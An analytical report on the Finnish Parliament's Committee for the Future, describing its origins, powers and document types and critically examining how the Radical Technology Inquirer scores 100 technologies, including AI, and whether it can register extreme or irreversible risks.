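# Finland's Committee for the Future on artificial intelligence and radical technologies

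## What the Committee is and what its documents mean

The Committee for the Future is a standing committee of the Finnish Parliament, the Eduskunta. Most of its documents carry its Finnish name, *tulevaisuusvaliokunta*. All 17 members are MPs. The committee replies to the long-term Report on the Future that each government must submit to Parliament once per electoral term, advises other committees, and assesses how new technology affects society. It was founded in 1993, and its counterpart in the cabinet is the Prime Minister, according to the Parliament of Finland's *Committee for the Future*.

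Technology has become a large part of the Committee's work. Since 2012 it has commissioned projects built on the Radical Technology Inquirer (RTI), a method for scoring 100 emerging technologies by maturity and by their effect on society over about 20 years. *Radical Technology Inquirer*, from the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA), gives May 2026 as the end date of the latest project. The Committee has also published studies and held hearings on artificial intelligence. Some of these technologies could cause very large-scale or irreparable harm. To judge how seriously the Committee took that possibility, readers need to know whose views each document presents, because the Committee's name appears on everything from essays by outside researchers to proposals that the full Parliament later approved.

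### Origins

Finland went into a severe recession in the early 1990s, after the collapse of the Soviet bloc. *Encouraging a longer time horizon* (Koskimaa and Raunio, 2020) traces the Committee to that shock, for which the country was unprepared. Two MPs from the Helsinki University of Technology, Eero Paloheimo of the Green League and Martti Tiuri of the conservative National Coalition, assembled a cross-party majority that wanted the government to report to Parliament on the long-term future and Parliament to have a committee to respond.

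The founders disagreed about the committee's purpose. Paloheimo, its first chair, cared most about the environment, while Tiuri, who chaired it from 1996 to 2003, put technology first. From 1993 to 1995, the first committee worked almost entirely on its reply to the government. Technology assessment became a major task only under the second committee, in 1996.

The Committee for the Future was temporary for its first seven years. In 1999 Parliament was rewriting its rules of procedure to fit a new constitution, and the draft made the Committee permanent. The Constitutional Law Committee (Perustuslakivaliokunta) voted 13 to 4 against permanence and removed the provision. In its report on the new rules, *Puhemiesneuvoston ehdotus uudeksi eduskunnan työjärjestykseksi* (1999), it argued that a standing committee exists mainly to prepare business for the plenary session, and that the Committee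 for the Future had never had the duty of preparing bills. It thought the work was important but wanted Parliament to organise it in some other form. The plenary overruled it by 96 to 73, and the Committee for the Future has been a standing committee since 2000.

### Members, staff and money

The Committee has 17 members and 9 deputies, the usual size under the rules in Eduskunnan kanslia's *Valiokuntaopas 2023* (2023), Parliament's official guide to committee work. Seats are divided according to the strength of the party groups. Anna Kontula of the Left Alliance chaired the meeting on 20 February 2026, and MPs from eight parties attended, according to the minutes in Tulevaisuusvaliokunta's *Pöytäkirja TuVP 5/2026 vp* (2026).

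The Committee has a staff of four, including a permanent expert from the Finland Futures Research Centre at the University of Turku. Maria Höyssä, who took up this role in 2017, described it in *Our foreign partners (6)*, an interview with the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch technology assessment body. She said she spent most of her time in contact with the outside specialists who write articles for the Committee or speak at its hearings. She added that the staff was too small to organise much public debate about technology, which the Rathenau Instituut does routinely.

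The Committee's research budget is small too. In planning slides, Tulevaisuusvaliokunta (2019) put it at 12,000 euros for 2019 and 92,000 euros a year for 2020 to 2022. That would not pay for a standing research department, so the Committee depends on commissioned authors and on experts who come to speak, sometimes hundreds in a year.

### Three tasks, and very little legislation

The Committee's main task is to reply to the Report on the Future, which now comes in two parts. It hears experts, writes a Committee report and proposes what Parliament should say to the government. Since 2017 it has done the same for the government's report on the United Nations' 2030 Agenda for sustainable development.

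Its second task is to give opinions on matters that other committees lead. Koskimaa and Raunio counted 82 such opinions between 2000 and 2018, or 4.3 a year, while the average for all committees between 2009 and 2017 was 19.6 a year. Only one of the 82 dealt with legislation, and the rest concerned budgets, government reports and similar papers.

Technology assessment is the Committee's third task, listed separately in its remit in the official guide. Most of this work falls under what Parliament calls "own matters", subjects the members choose themselves. A new committee typically hears experts for more than six months before it settles its list. In Tulevaisuusvaliokunta's *Selvitys eduskunnan perustuslaissa turvatun tiedonsaantioikeuden toteutumisesta* (2020), an opinion on Parliament's right to information, the members wrote that a committee free to ask about anything may still fail to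 ask about the right things. One remedy is a yearly open hearing at which research bodies decide what to tell the MPs.

The Committee does not normally lead on legislation. The Parliament of Finland's leaflet *Committee for the Future* (2018) presents this as the main difference between it and the committees that each cover a particular field. The Commerce Committee handles technology and technical safety, and the Transport and Communications Committee handles the security of public communications networks. If the Committee for the Future concluded that a dangerous technology needed strict limits, the bill imposing them would ordinarily go to another committee.

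Own matters also lack a regular route to the plenary. The Audit Committee and the Intelligence Oversight Committee may bring a report on a subject of their own choosing to the full Parliament, but the Committee for the Future may not. Its secretariat asked for the same right on 2 June 2026, in Tulevaisuusvaliokunta's *Tulevaisuusvaliokunnan vireillepano-oikeus* (2026), a memorandum to the Speaker's Council. The secretariat pointed out that the plenary takes up the Committee's business six times in an electoral term, twice for the 2030 Agenda report and twice for each of the two parts of the Report on the Future. The Finnish entry in EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, which dates from 2013, already contained this complaint. It described a topical debate as a problematic way for the plenary to discuss own matters, but the only one then available. MPs may thus debate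 a technology survey, but the Committee cannot turn it into a report for Parliament to vote on.

Researchers differ on how much influence this leaves. Arter (2000), in *The model for parliaments in the future*, argued that the Committee helps to set a wider policy agenda though it has no routine role in law-making. He relied mainly on a questionnaire and interviews with the 17 members, who had an interest in judging their own work favourably. Koskimaa and Raunio, who also interviewed senior parliamentary officials, found the influence mostly indirect. Members use what they learn on the Committee in later posts, and four of the six prime ministers appointed since 2000 had sat on it. People in the ministries also read its work. Koskimaa and Raunio acknowledged that one could also see the Committee as a "harmless sideshow".

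### Whose view a document gives

The table lists the five kinds of document that recur in the Committee's work on technology, from least to most authoritative. The first two are close in authority, since neither commits the Committee to anything.

| Document | Whose view it gives | What can follow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Committee publication (TuVJ) | The authors', except in parts the Committee writes itself | Members, ministries and the public may use it |
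| Expert statement | The expert's, or that of the expert's organisation | The Committee may draw on it in an opinion or report |
| Committee opinion (TuVL) | The Committee's | The lead committee considers it and attaches it to its own report |
| Committee report (TuVM) | The Committee's, as a proposal to Parliament | The plenary debates it and decides |
| Position adopted by Parliament | Parliament's | The government must account for what it has done |

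The Committee's publications are the easiest of its documents to misread, because other people may have written most of the text. The Committee for the Future's *Cross-sectoral leading of knowledge and technology policies* (2023) appeared in the Committee's own series, but the Committee wrote only the foreword and a set of conclusions. Taneli Heikka wrote the project summary, and more than 30 authors supplied the 17 expert statements that fill most of the volume. If one of those statements called for a minister of technology, the proposal would belong to the people who signed it. It would become the Committee's only if the members repeated it in their own part, and even then Parliament would not have considered it. The Committee for the Future's *The most important future questions for the World Summit of the Committees* (2023) is organized similarly, with a foreword by the Committee and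 30 responses from outside.

Höyssä explained that all the Committee's members sign the foreword of most publications so that they feel committed to the work. A signature shows that an MP backed the study, but it is weak evidence that the MP agreed with any particular finding, especially in a survey of 100 technologies.

An expert statement is even weaker evidence of what the members thought. At the meeting of 20 February 2026 the Committee heard officials and researchers on environmental measures, and the secretariat filed the written statements separately under the names of those who gave them. Several members attended only part of that item, and according to the minutes the meeting no longer had a quorum. The hearing went ahead anyway because it required no decision. A warning in the Committee's files therefore shows little more than that somebody gave it to the Committee. Experts also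 contradict one another. In their 2020 opinion the members described this as a more common problem than a shortage of information, and gave the advice they had received on COVID-19 as an example.

A Committee opinion states the members' own views. They settle the text in a meeting, the document lists those who took part, and anyone who disagrees may attach a dissent. Members can request little through an opinion. The 2020 opinion contains several pages of argument and ends with a single request, that the Constitutional Law Committee take that argument into account.

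A Committee report carries more weight because it goes to the plenary. The members' own judgments are usually easy to spot in it. Early in 2023, for instance, the Committee called it regrettable that the government had delivered its Report on the Future only that January, which left Parliament to handle a broad document at the last minute. A report that replies to the government in this way must also contain the exact wording of a position for Parliament to adopt. The plenary debates the proposed wording and decides the final text.

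Under the rules of procedure, the reasoning in a Committee report counts as adopted unless Parliament decides otherwise. A warning in it can therefore become part of Parliament's reasoning without any MP having discussed that sentence on the floor. The report's position usually consists of numbered demands, called resolutions, addressed to the government. Officials enter these in a public register, and the government reports each year on what it has done about them. They stay in force across elections until the Committee and Parliament accept that they have served their purpose. Of ten resolutions that Parliament adopted on the Committee's proposal on 4 March 2019, one was still in force in 2023, a demand that the government make the Report on the Future more effective, according to Tulevaisuusvaliokunta's *Valiokunnan lausunto TuVL 1/2023 vp* (2023).

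Höyssä called resolutions the Committee's most powerful weapon, since the government has to follow them up. But they are political demands rather than law, and a vote on a government report cannot bring down a minister. Koskimaa and Raunio found that many resolutions are so general, and spread responsibility over so many ministries, that they are hard to carry out or check. They suggested that the vagueness may come from compromise between parties or from the breadth of the subject. Whatever the cause, an expert's sharp warning may well become vaguer by the time it is written into a resolution.

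### Extreme risk, irreversible harm and four questions

The Committee's official remit mentions development, sustainability, research methods and the effects of technology, but not risk or catastrophe, so this report defines two terms. An *extreme risk* is a possible harm on the scale of a national or global catastrophe, up to human extinction. *Irreversible harm* is damage of any size that later decisions cannot undo.

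A loss can be irreversible, a national catastrophe, or both. If an engineered organism wiped out the only population of a rare fish, the loss would be irreversible but not a national catastrophe. A long nationwide failure of power and payments would be a catastrophe, but the country could rebuild much of what it lost. Human extinction is both. Ordinary disruption, such as an industry closing, an occupation shrinking or a public service having to change, is neither. It harms the people affected, but later governments still have the means to respond.

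Documents as different as a 2,000-page survey and a two-page statement are hard to compare directly, but four questions make it possible. These questions are a standard for readers to apply, one the Committee never committed to meeting.

1. *Did the authors or speakers name the harm?* Words such as "threat" or "challenge" are too loose. A reader should be able to tell what would happen, and to whom.
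2. *Did they assess its likelihood or its scale?* A figure is not necessary. A reasoned judgment that one outcome is more probable than another, or would kill more people, is enough. The bare remark that something "could" happen is not.
3. *Did they tell irreversible damage apart from ordinary disruption?* Calling a change radical, fast or profound does not settle whether anyone could reverse it.
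4. *Did a recommendation follow?* It should bear on the harm in question, and it counts for more if it gives somebody a task that others can later check.

Each answer applies only to the people who wrote or spoke the words. If a commissioned author describes a catastrophe and estimates its likelihood, the answer to the first two questions is yes for that author but remains open for the Committee and for Parliament. The significance of an omission depends on the document's length and purpose. An opinion on the yearly budget can leave out human extinction without telling us much about its writers, but the same gap in a survey of the 100 most radical technologies of the next 20 years would need explaining. Omissions are most informative when a danger appears at one level and not at the next, for example when several experts describe it at a hearing and the Committee's report on the same matter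 leaves it out. We then know that the members received the warning, though not why they didn't pass it on.

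## How the Radical Technology Inquirer scores technologies

Each of the 100 technologies in an RTI survey receives a single score. A technology earns points for its possible effect on 20 areas of life, such as transport, food and health care, and the points count for more the closer the technology is to the market. The scores produce a ranking, which the method's developers regard as the survey's core result. The scoring method matters for anyone interested in extreme risk, because a danger that isn't counted in the score can't raise a technology's rank.

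Linturi, Höyssä and colleagues (2022) describe the 2018 version in a journal article also titled *Radical Technology Inquirer*. Two of its four authors designed the method. They are Risto Linturi, a futurist, and Osmo Kuusi, a futures researcher who has advised the Committee since 1999. The other two were Höyssä, the Committee's senior adviser, and Ville Vähämäki, a Finns Party MP who had chaired the subcommittee that first asked for such a tool. The Committee paid for the work and commented on the basic design, but according to the article it had no influence on the data or the analysis.

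### From news stories to 100 technologies

The evidence is science and technology news. For the first survey, in 2013, one author hosted a Facebook discussion where anyone could suggest breakthroughs, and the group has grown since. Every new thread must open with a link to a breakthrough, or to a major advance in an older technology, that could radically change at least one of the 20 areas.

Up to 2,600 people took part in the discussion group for the 2018 survey, and they started 40 to 60 threads a month. The authors kept 1,600 links suggested by 213 people, 26 of them women. Nearly all the contributors were Finnish because the group works in Finnish, though almost all the links led to pages in English. The authors often preferred popular science to the original papers, which are harder to read and obtain, and checked facts where they thought it necessary. Linturi (2018) showed part of the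 log of links in slides that April. One entry reported that an AI program had beaten an expert pilot in simulated air combat, and the next reported that a robot lawyer had won 64% of its cases.

The links were then sorted into ten broad groups, which were divided into *anticipated radical technologies* (ARTs). An ART is a cluster of solutions that serve the same function, such as "autonomous cars and trucks", rather than a single invention. ARTs differ from one another in the obstacles that researchers still have to overcome. Solar panels and fuel cells both produce electricity, for example, but count as two ARTs because their obstacles are so different. A driverless car is one ART, and several of its components are separate ARTs because they also have other uses.

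An ART has to meet three requirements. Recent research or early sales must show promise. Its function must be understandable and capable of being mature and influential by 2037. Its possible effects must be recognisable from reliable science news or the survey's workshops. The list has exactly 100 ARTs because a round number is easy to communicate, and the few leftovers went into a residual category. The article describes this search for promising technologies but no parallel search for accidents, misuse or near misses.

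### Twenty needs and two ways of meeting each

The 20 areas are *global value-producing networks* (GVNs). A GVN includes everyone involved in meeting one need, such as moving goods or staying healthy. Linturi began with an intuitive list and compared it with industrial classifications and directories like the Yellow Pages. He placed each type of organisation under the need it mainly serves, so churches, for example, went under existential meaning. He added a GVN whenever an organisation didn't fit, until every organisation had a place. The authors also checked the list against eight dimensions of human well-being, including health, the environment and physical insecurity, that a commission led by the economist Joseph Stiglitz had proposed.

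Each GVN has a main goal and some values that affect how people want to reach it. In logistics, the goal is to move goods, and the values include ease, accuracy and cost. Each GVN also has a dominant *regime*, which is the established way of meeting the need, and a challenger regime, which is a rival way that new technology makes possible.

| GVN | Dominant regime | Challenger regime |
| --- | --- | --- |
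| Passenger transport | Private cars with drivers, public transport | Driverless transport as a service |
| Health care | A health care system and general recommendations | Self-diagnosis, health games, individual nutrition |
| Acquiring information | Certified research, reports, news | AI, crowdsourcing, personal instruments |
| Safety and security | Material safety in society, social security | Decentralised, individual and crowdsourced security |
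| Power structures | Regional and opaque power | Decisions organised by subject, wherever people live |

The concept of a regime comes from research on how societies move from one technical system to another, above all the work of Frank Geels. In that research, a regime includes habits, skills, laws and contracts as well as machines, which is why it resists change. New technologies grow in niches at first, and may later combine and displace the regime. The RTI assumes that the old and new regimes will exist side by side by 2037, and assesses which technologies could strengthen the new one. It does not try to forecast each step of the transition.

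### Maturity and points

The Radical Technology Inquirer scores technologies on two scales. The first measures maturity, from 1 for a new theoretical result to 7 for products already competing in shops.

| Maturity | What has happened |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | A reliable research team has published a theoretical model showing that the underlying principle is possible |
| 2 | Credible laboratory tests have verified the model in the relevant field, and research groups have funding |
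| 3 | A laboratory prototype has the necessary function, but cost or durability remains a problem |
| 4 | A working prototype has met the requirements for commercial use and improves on earlier solutions in benefits or production cost |
| 5 | Several well-funded companies are competing to develop a production prototype, or one is nearly ready and investment in production has begun |
| 6 | Customers are receiving growing numbers of products, and producers have money to expand |
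| 7 | Competing products are on sale, demand is rising, and industry, customers or venture capital are financing growth |

Linturi, Höyssä and colleagues wrote this scale themselves because they found that NASA's readiness levels put too little weight on funding and on the interest of researchers and markets.

The second scale measures effect. The 100 ARTs and 20 GVNs form 2,000 pairs, and each pair gets a number of points and a short statement of what the technology might do for that need. In Linturi's slides, for instance, 3D printing with cultivated cells scores 5 in health care because doctors could print a new organ to replace a damaged one. It scores 3 in the GVN for producing experiences because it could provide exotic food such as dodo steaks, and it scores 0 in energy.

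| Points | Effect once the technology matures | Average size in the developed world |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No tangible evidence of an effect | None |
| 1 | Concrete benefits that make the technology worth using for the stated purpose | No threshold |
| 3 | A tangible effect on the goal of the GVN | €2–20, or 1–10 hours, per person per year |
| 5 | A significant effect on that goal | €20–200, or 10–100 hours, per person per year |
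| 10 | One possible way of making the challenger regime work | Over €200 per person per year, or a weekly effect on the everyday life of at least one person in ten |
| 20 | A necessary and irreplaceable part of the challenger regime | The same as for 10 points |

The scorers estimate an effect in both money and time and use whichever is larger. For robotic legs, which could let people climb stairs instead of relying on a walking frame, they would estimate how many people will use the legs in 2037 and for how long. The thresholds are loose, and the original Finnish report expressed them as sums suited to the size of Finland's economy.

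The final step is a short formula:

**Anticipated total value = maturity × sum of the points in all 20 GVNs**

The highest possible total is 7 × 20 × 20, or 2,800. No technology came close to that in 2018.

### Neural networks and deep learning: a worked example

"Neural networks and deep learning", the family of methods behind most of today's AI, ranked first in 2018. The evidence on AI was spread over several ARTs, so speech recognition, chatbots, and the recognition of faces and emotions each had their own entry. Neural networks received a maturity score of 5, the stage at which well-funded companies compete over production prototypes. Linturi's slides contain the full row of scores.

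| Points | GVNs that received them | Subtotal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | Automation of work; work and income; acquiring information; power structures | 80 |
| 10 | Passenger transport; logistics; sustenance; exchange; health care; proficiency and its proof; producing experiences | 70 |
| 5 | Manufacturing of goods; built environment; remote impact; redressing disabilities; safety and security; collaboration and trust; existential meaning | 35 |
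| 3 | Energy supply; materials | 6 |
| | Sum | 191 |

The sum of 191 times a maturity of 5 gives 955. Autonomous cars and trucks came second with 134 × 5, or 670.

Some of these scores follow almost directly from how Linturi and Kuusi defined the challenger regime. The challenger regime for acquiring information consists partly of AI, so neural networks could hardly be anything but irreplaceable there. The score of 20 for power structures is harder to interpret. It shows that Linturi and Kuusi thought neural networks necessary for a new way of making collective decisions, but a reader has to look up the short statement accompanying the score to find out why.

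Maturity can change the ranking considerably. The ART for AI that performs local work on a global basis had a sum of 159, the second highest among the top 25, but its maturity was only 4 and it ranked fourth with a score of 636. A sensor technology for scanning and positioning had a sum of 93 but ranked higher because its maturity was 7.

### What changed after 2013, and who gave the points

*100 opportunities for Finland and the world* (Linturi, Kuusi and Ahlqvist 2015), the English edition of the 2013 survey, used 25 indicators. Twenty were effects on GVNs, scored 1, 3, 5, 10 or 20, much as they were later. The other five were maturity (1 to 4), scientific promise (0 to 2), commercial research and development worldwide (0 to 1), Finnish competence (0 to 1) and Finnish access to the relevant markets (0 to 3). A technology's total score was the sum of the 20 effects multiplied by the sum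 of the other five, in which maturity had the most weight. The top 25 technologies received four stars, the next 25 received three, and so on.

That formula suited a search for exports, because a technology ranked lower if Finnish companies lacked the skills or customers for it, however much it might change life in Finland. The 2018 version dropped both national indicators. Vähämäki explained in his preface to Linturi and Kuusi's *Societal transformation 2018–2037* (2018) that the project had replaced the section on export customers with consultations with trade unions, ministries and research institutes. The Committee now wanted to use the tool to identify 100 objectives for legislation and 100 future professions, and the project found 200 professions.

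The 2018 report also lengthened the maturity scale from four steps to seven and gave the GVNs their pairs of regimes. In 2013 the name of a GVN often contained the expected change, as in "automation of passenger vehicle traffic". In 2018 that GVN became "passenger transport", with driverless services as the challenger. The new list no longer had a separate area for "national defence and antiterrorism", but it had a broader one for safety and security. *Societal transformations 2026* (Björkroth, Linturi and colleagues, 2026) kept the 100 ARTs and 20 regimes, though generative AI now carried out most of the steps.

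Very few people have done the scoring. The effects in the 2013 survey were what its three authors called "ad hoc judgments of four evaluators", namely themselves and Olli Hietanen, then the Committee's permanent expert. In 2018 Linturi and Kuusi scored all 2,000 pairs themselves. They submitted the results to the online group and to 12 workshops with 88 experts, whom Finnish innovation organisations had chosen independently, and then settled the final figures.

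Linturi, Höyssä and colleagues list this dependence on two people first among the method's limitations. They defend it by arguing that a 5 should mean the same in food as in transport. Nobody is an expert in every field, so the alternative would be separate panels, which would need an unrealistic amount of time to agree on a common standard. This is a reasonable argument for having the same two people score everything, but the article contains no scores by anyone else, so readers cannot tell how far the ranking depends on Linturi's and Kuusi's own views.

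### Large change, good or bad

A high score means large change. To earn points, a technology must be able to add something substantial to existing practice, for instance by saving money, making daily life easier, or "strengthening or weakening the structures of power". The formula subtracts nothing for harmful effects, and the authors acknowledge that most people would consider some of their examples negative.

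In logistics, for example, power lasers and ray guns received 1 point because they can efficiently disrupt traffic. The 3D printing of buildings and structures also received 1 point, because machines could use it to repair roads. Both points count equally toward the total. Likewise, neural networks would receive the same 20 points for power structures whether the technology helped citizens govern themselves or helped a small group control them.

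The criteria lean towards benefits. The definition of 1 point refers to "concrete benefits", and the higher scores depend on a technology's value for the goal of the GVN. Scorers could therefore treat a harm as a kind of use, as they did with ray guns, or overlook it because it served no goal. The ranking is not a list of the best technologies, and it may not give harms the same weight as benefits.

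### Could a catastrophe show up in the score?

The scale doesn't distinguish sizes above €200 per person per year, which is €1.1 billion for a country of 5.5 million people. An annual loss of €300 per person and the collapse of the whole economy both fall in the "over €200" category. The step from 10 to 20 points doesn't measure size either, because it depends on whether the challenger regime could do without the technology. Deaths have no unit of their own, so a scorer would have to express them in euros, hours or disturbed weekly routines.

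The scores also leave out permanence, because euros and hours per year cannot distinguish one terrible year from a permanent loss. The Committee's report acknowledges that the method does not trace how technologies and GVNs develop between 2018 and 2037, and so misses *path dependence*, the way early choices can close off later ones. Some irreversible harms would also have no obvious place in the table. Although the environment was on the well-being checklist, none of the 20 GVNs has the protection of nature as its goal. It appears mainly as a condition attached to other goals, such as producing materials with few negative impacts. Scorers might have to enter the extinction of a rare fish, for example, under food or existential meaning.

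Maturity in the formula roughly measures how likely a technology is to overcome its remaining obstacles in time. A risk assessment needs a different likelihood, that of somebody misusing a technology that works, and the formula doesn't measure it. The points represent the greatest potential effect on a need and are not reduced for the chance that the effect never happens. Multiplying by maturity also pushes early technologies down the list, since a technology at step 1 gets a seventh of the total that the same points would earn at step 7. This makes sense for finding out what may change society soonest, but it is unhelpful for extreme risk, because lawmakers have the most room to act before a dangerous technology reaches the market.

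The idea of a regime creates a more basic difficulty, because the dominant and challenger regimes both meet the need and differ only in the means. A future in which people cannot get food or electricity at all fits neither regime. Since 10 and 20 points go to technologies that help to bring about a challenger regime, a technology that could destroy a system without replacing it would, on a strict reading, get no more than 5. The Radical Technology Inquirer leaves room for a 21st area, called "Wasteland", but this is for needs that scarcely exist yet, such as organising life on Mars.

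Adding up scores across 20 areas can then hide any danger the scorers did record. A technology that scores 3 in seven areas ranks above an equally mature one that scores 20 in a single area and zero elsewhere, because its scores add up to 21. Yet its seven effects together are worth at most €140 per person a year, while the single effect is worth over €200 and has no upper limit. The technology in 25th place in 2018 scored 360. A fully mature technology with the top score in two areas and zero in the other 18 would score only 280, so it could not have made the top 25.

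Linturi, Höyssä and colleagues report that cloud computing got 10 points in one area and between 1 and 5 in 13 others, for a total of 57. Curing and preventing dementia got 20 for health care, 10 for existential meaning and a few small scores, for a total of 44. Cloud computing scored higher even before maturity was counted, which widened the gap to 399 against 132.

They intended this result. The sum is supposed to indicate how much support a technology will attract from researchers and investors, and a technology with uses in many industries attracts more. Their example was the internet in 1993, which was immature and not obviously essential to anything, but would probably have earned 1 to 5 points in most areas and so a high total. A method that looked only for the largest effect might have missed it. This is a good argument for using the sum to spot general-purpose technologies. The argument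 is much weaker for dangers, because investors have no reason to finance a technology in proportion to the harm it might do.

The Committee's later slides on technology and sustainable development, *Johdatus kestävän kehityksen teknologioiden ennakointiin* (2019), use a ranking that favours breadth even more. Neural networks have a "genericity" of 3,820, which equals their total of 191 points multiplied by the 20 areas in which they scored above zero. The other leading figures fit the same rule. A technology with 20 points in one area and none elsewhere would get 20.

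The scoring rules leave out indirect effects, which largely prevents a technology that might cause a catastrophe from scoring highly in every area it would affect, even though a pandemic or a long power failure disrupts transport, work, food and health care together. In the report's example, virtual reality glasses may lead people to spend more time on immaterial goods and need fewer deliveries, but the scorers do not count that under logistics. By the same reasoning, an attack on the power grid would count under energy or security, but the resulting empty shops would not be counted in any area.

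Neural networks ranked first in 2018 with a total of 955, and received 5 points for safety and security. If Linturi and Kuusi had taken a much gloomier view of safety and given them 20, the total would have risen by about 8%, to 1,030, and the rank would have stayed the same. The method directed attention to AI because AI has many uses, and neural networks would still have ranked first if everybody involved had thought AI perfectly safe.

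### Where the surveys put threats instead

The surveys cover harm outside the formula. The 2013 edition discusses the threats from each GVN and how to prepare for them, and the 2018 survey lists possible benefits and threats for each change of regime. Linturi also presented a table that rated the effect of every GVN on ten social goals, using one to three pluses for benefits and one to three minuses for harms, without offsetting one against the other. Power structures received two pluses and three minuses for freedom and democracy, and three of each for health and well-being.

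That table rates whole areas of society, though, so readers cannot trace three minuses to a particular technology. Three is also the maximum, so a serious setback and a national catastrophe can receive the same mark. Only the written descriptions can identify an extreme or irreversible harm and explain how it might happen. Neither the minuses nor the descriptions affect a technology's place in the ranking.

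The authors would probably reply that the RTI maps possible change for people who design policy and was never meant as a risk register, which would list dangers with their likelihood and severity. This fits their stated aim of showing which established ways of meeting common needs new technology may overturn within 20 years, early enough for Parliament to adapt laws and infrastructure. They concede that any single score may be inaccurate but consider the scores good enough for comparing 100 technologies. They leave it to policymakers to decide whether a change is desirable. They also argue that nobody can judge a technology's effect on sustainable development apart from the system in which people use it. If they are right, a harm score for each technology would seem more precise than it is.

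This is a fair defence of the number, but a weaker one of the exercise as a whole. The same authors write that decision-makers need the overview partly to prevent harmful outcomes, which requires somebody to identify the worst ones. The project could have separately noted the gravest plausible harm, and whether anyone could undo it, without changing the ranking. But its priorities were different. In his preface to the 2018 survey, Vähämäki described the 100 legislative objectives as ways to streamline the adoption of technologies.

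### Published judgments of the method's validity

Vasamo (2015), in *The Radical Technology Inquirer (RTI) tool for technology anticipation and evaluation*, tested the 2013 version against criteria that Kuusi and two colleagues had proposed for futures research. They call the full set of futures that a study identifies its *futures map*, and offer six criteria for deciding which of two maps is more valid for the same users. The better map

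1. contains more possible futures that may be relevant to the users' vision or to what they find acceptable;
2. does more to identify the most relevant ones;
3. has scenarios that fit more of the causally relevant facts;
4. explains more facts per scenario;
5. makes sense to more users;
6. gives a better understanding to the users who already understand the other map.

Vasamo found the RTI quite strong on the four criteria about content and evidence and weaker on the two about users' understanding, mainly because its results came as a long report and a spreadsheet. She also thought that a Finnish-language Facebook group might exclude important experts and let in uninformed opinions, and suggested an anonymous platform and a wider panel for the scoring. The 2018 workshops partly provided that wider panel. Her verdict was not fully independent, because she had translated and edited the English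 edition of the survey with Kuusi, who had helped create both the tool and the criteria.

The criteria are also a weak test for extreme risk. A map does better on the first criterion if it has more futures that are relevant to what its users want or would accept, and a disaster nobody wants to consider may not qualify. On the fourth criterion, a study could score lower for including disasters. If a survey explains 1,600 facts with 20 scenarios, it has 80 facts per scenario. Adding 20 disaster scenarios that explain no new facts would halve the figure to 40. Vasamo did not examine either problem, and she named no rival map to compare with the RTI on the content criteria.

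Linturi, Höyssä and colleagues discuss four limitations of their method: it relies on two scorers, it leaves out path dependence, it gives each technology only one maturity value for all 20 areas, and, because it covers everything, it must be coarse and assume fixed needs. They do not list the lack of negative scores, the ceiling on the effect scale or the treatment of rare disasters. They cite a 2016 follow-up, which found that the technologies with the highest scores in 2013 had on average matured fastest. This is evidence that the scores are related to technical progress, but the follow-up did not test whether the predicted effects on society, good or bad, had occurred.

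## What the surveys of 2013 to 2018 found

Artificial intelligence had no entry of its own in the Committee's first survey of radical technologies, in 2013. In the 2018 results, it accounted for seven of the twelve technologies that the Committee expected to affect society most widely. Over the same years, the purpose of the surveys widened from finding exports to preparing legislation, and the Committee began to add its own warnings. These mostly concerned ordinary disruption to occupations, property and ways of life, rather than extreme risk or irreversible harm.

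### 2013: sensors, health and exports

Linturi and colleagues gave 25 technologies their top rating of four stars. Several concerned the body, including complete DNA sequencing, diagnostic biochips, continuous health monitoring, drugs to prevent dementia, and robotic legs. Others were digital services or interfaces, such as cloud computing, schools in the cloud, electronic money, and augmented reality glasses, which lay computer images over the wearer's view. The list also included self-driving cars, 3D printing of goods, cheap solar energy, and cellulose nanofibre, a wood-based material of interest to Finland's large forest industry.

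The entry for open data and big data also had four stars. In a retrospective from April 2026, the Committee named it the leader of 2013 and said its reports first used the term "artificial intelligence" in 2016. The headings of the 2013 survey are consistent with that date, since the term appears in none of the 100 titles or 11 group names. Much of what people now call AI was in the survey under other names, with lower ratings. Pattern recognition, speech recognition and translation, and the recognition of emotions had three stars each, and predictive analytics had two.

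Vähämäki told Finnish readers that the survey's policy recommendations supported economic growth and exports. The Finnish edition came out in September 2013, the month Nokia agreed to sell its phone business to Microsoft. Finland badly needed new products to sell. One chapter covered export industries in which Finland could lose its lead if competitors adopted new technology faster.

### 2016: which technologies had moved

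In *Technological change 2013–2016*, Linturi (2016) checked how far the 100 technologies had advanced in three years. He used more than a thousand news links from 132 members of the survey's Facebook group, which by then had 1,660 members. He also looked up each technology separately and found advances that the group had missed. The technologies that had advanced fastest received five pluses.

Ten of them came from the 2013 top 25:

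- DNA sequencing
- biochips for diagnosis
- continuous health monitoring
- remote work and organisations that form on the internet
- augmented reality glasses
- real-time 3D modelling of the environment
- "material radar", a family of sensors that identify what things are made of
- self-driving cars
- 3D printing of goods
- solar energy

Four technologies from lower down the list also received five pluses: drugs based on genetically modified organisms, organ regrowth, quadcopters (small drones with four rotors), and ultralight materials. Seven of the top 25 had made no significant progress. Linturi proposed dropping some technologies because they were advancing slowly or had already made their main breakthrough.

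The average rate of progress was 3.64 for the top quarter of the 2013 ranking, 3.36 for the second, 3.00 for the third and 2.76 for the last. Linturi called this a remarkable success for the method, and Vähämäki thought the model was one of the best in the world, "if not the best". A useful forecast would produce this order, but the result is weaker evidence than they suggested. The 2013 scores already included maturity and commercial research, so they favoured technologies that were about to advance, as Linturi acknowledged. He had also helped to set those scores and now graded the progress. His news links came from volunteers, who probably posted more about technologies that already excited people.

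The review gave artificial intelligence its own heading for the first time. Linturi sorted the technologies into ten new groups, including "Artificial intelligence (AI) and algorithmic reasoning", and proposed monitoring two new categories, "General AI" and "verbots" (robots that converse and write). AI got about six of the roughly 90 pages on recent developments, compared with 14 for energy.

### 2018: neural networks in front

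The Committee for the Future later recalled that neural networks and deep learning led the 2018 ranking with a total of 955, compared with 670 for autonomous cars and trucks. Slides the Committee presented in October 2019 instead rank the technologies by "genericity", which is based on breadth and not maturity. The table lists the twelve leaders beside their closest 2013 counterparts. The matches are approximate because Linturi and Kuusi redrew many of the categories.

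| Technology in 2018 | Genericity | Closest entry in 2013 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neural networks and deep learning | 3,820 | Pattern recognition (three stars) |
| AI that does local work globally | 3,021 | None |
| Robot cars for people and goods | 2,010 | Self-driving car (four) |
| Material radar and hyperspectral cameras | 1,854 | Material radar (four) |
| Radical growth in computing power | 1,760 | Extremely dense processors (four) |
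| Ubiquitous computing and the internet of things | 1,666 | None |
| Recognising and projecting faces and emotions | 1,598 | Human recognition systems (three) |
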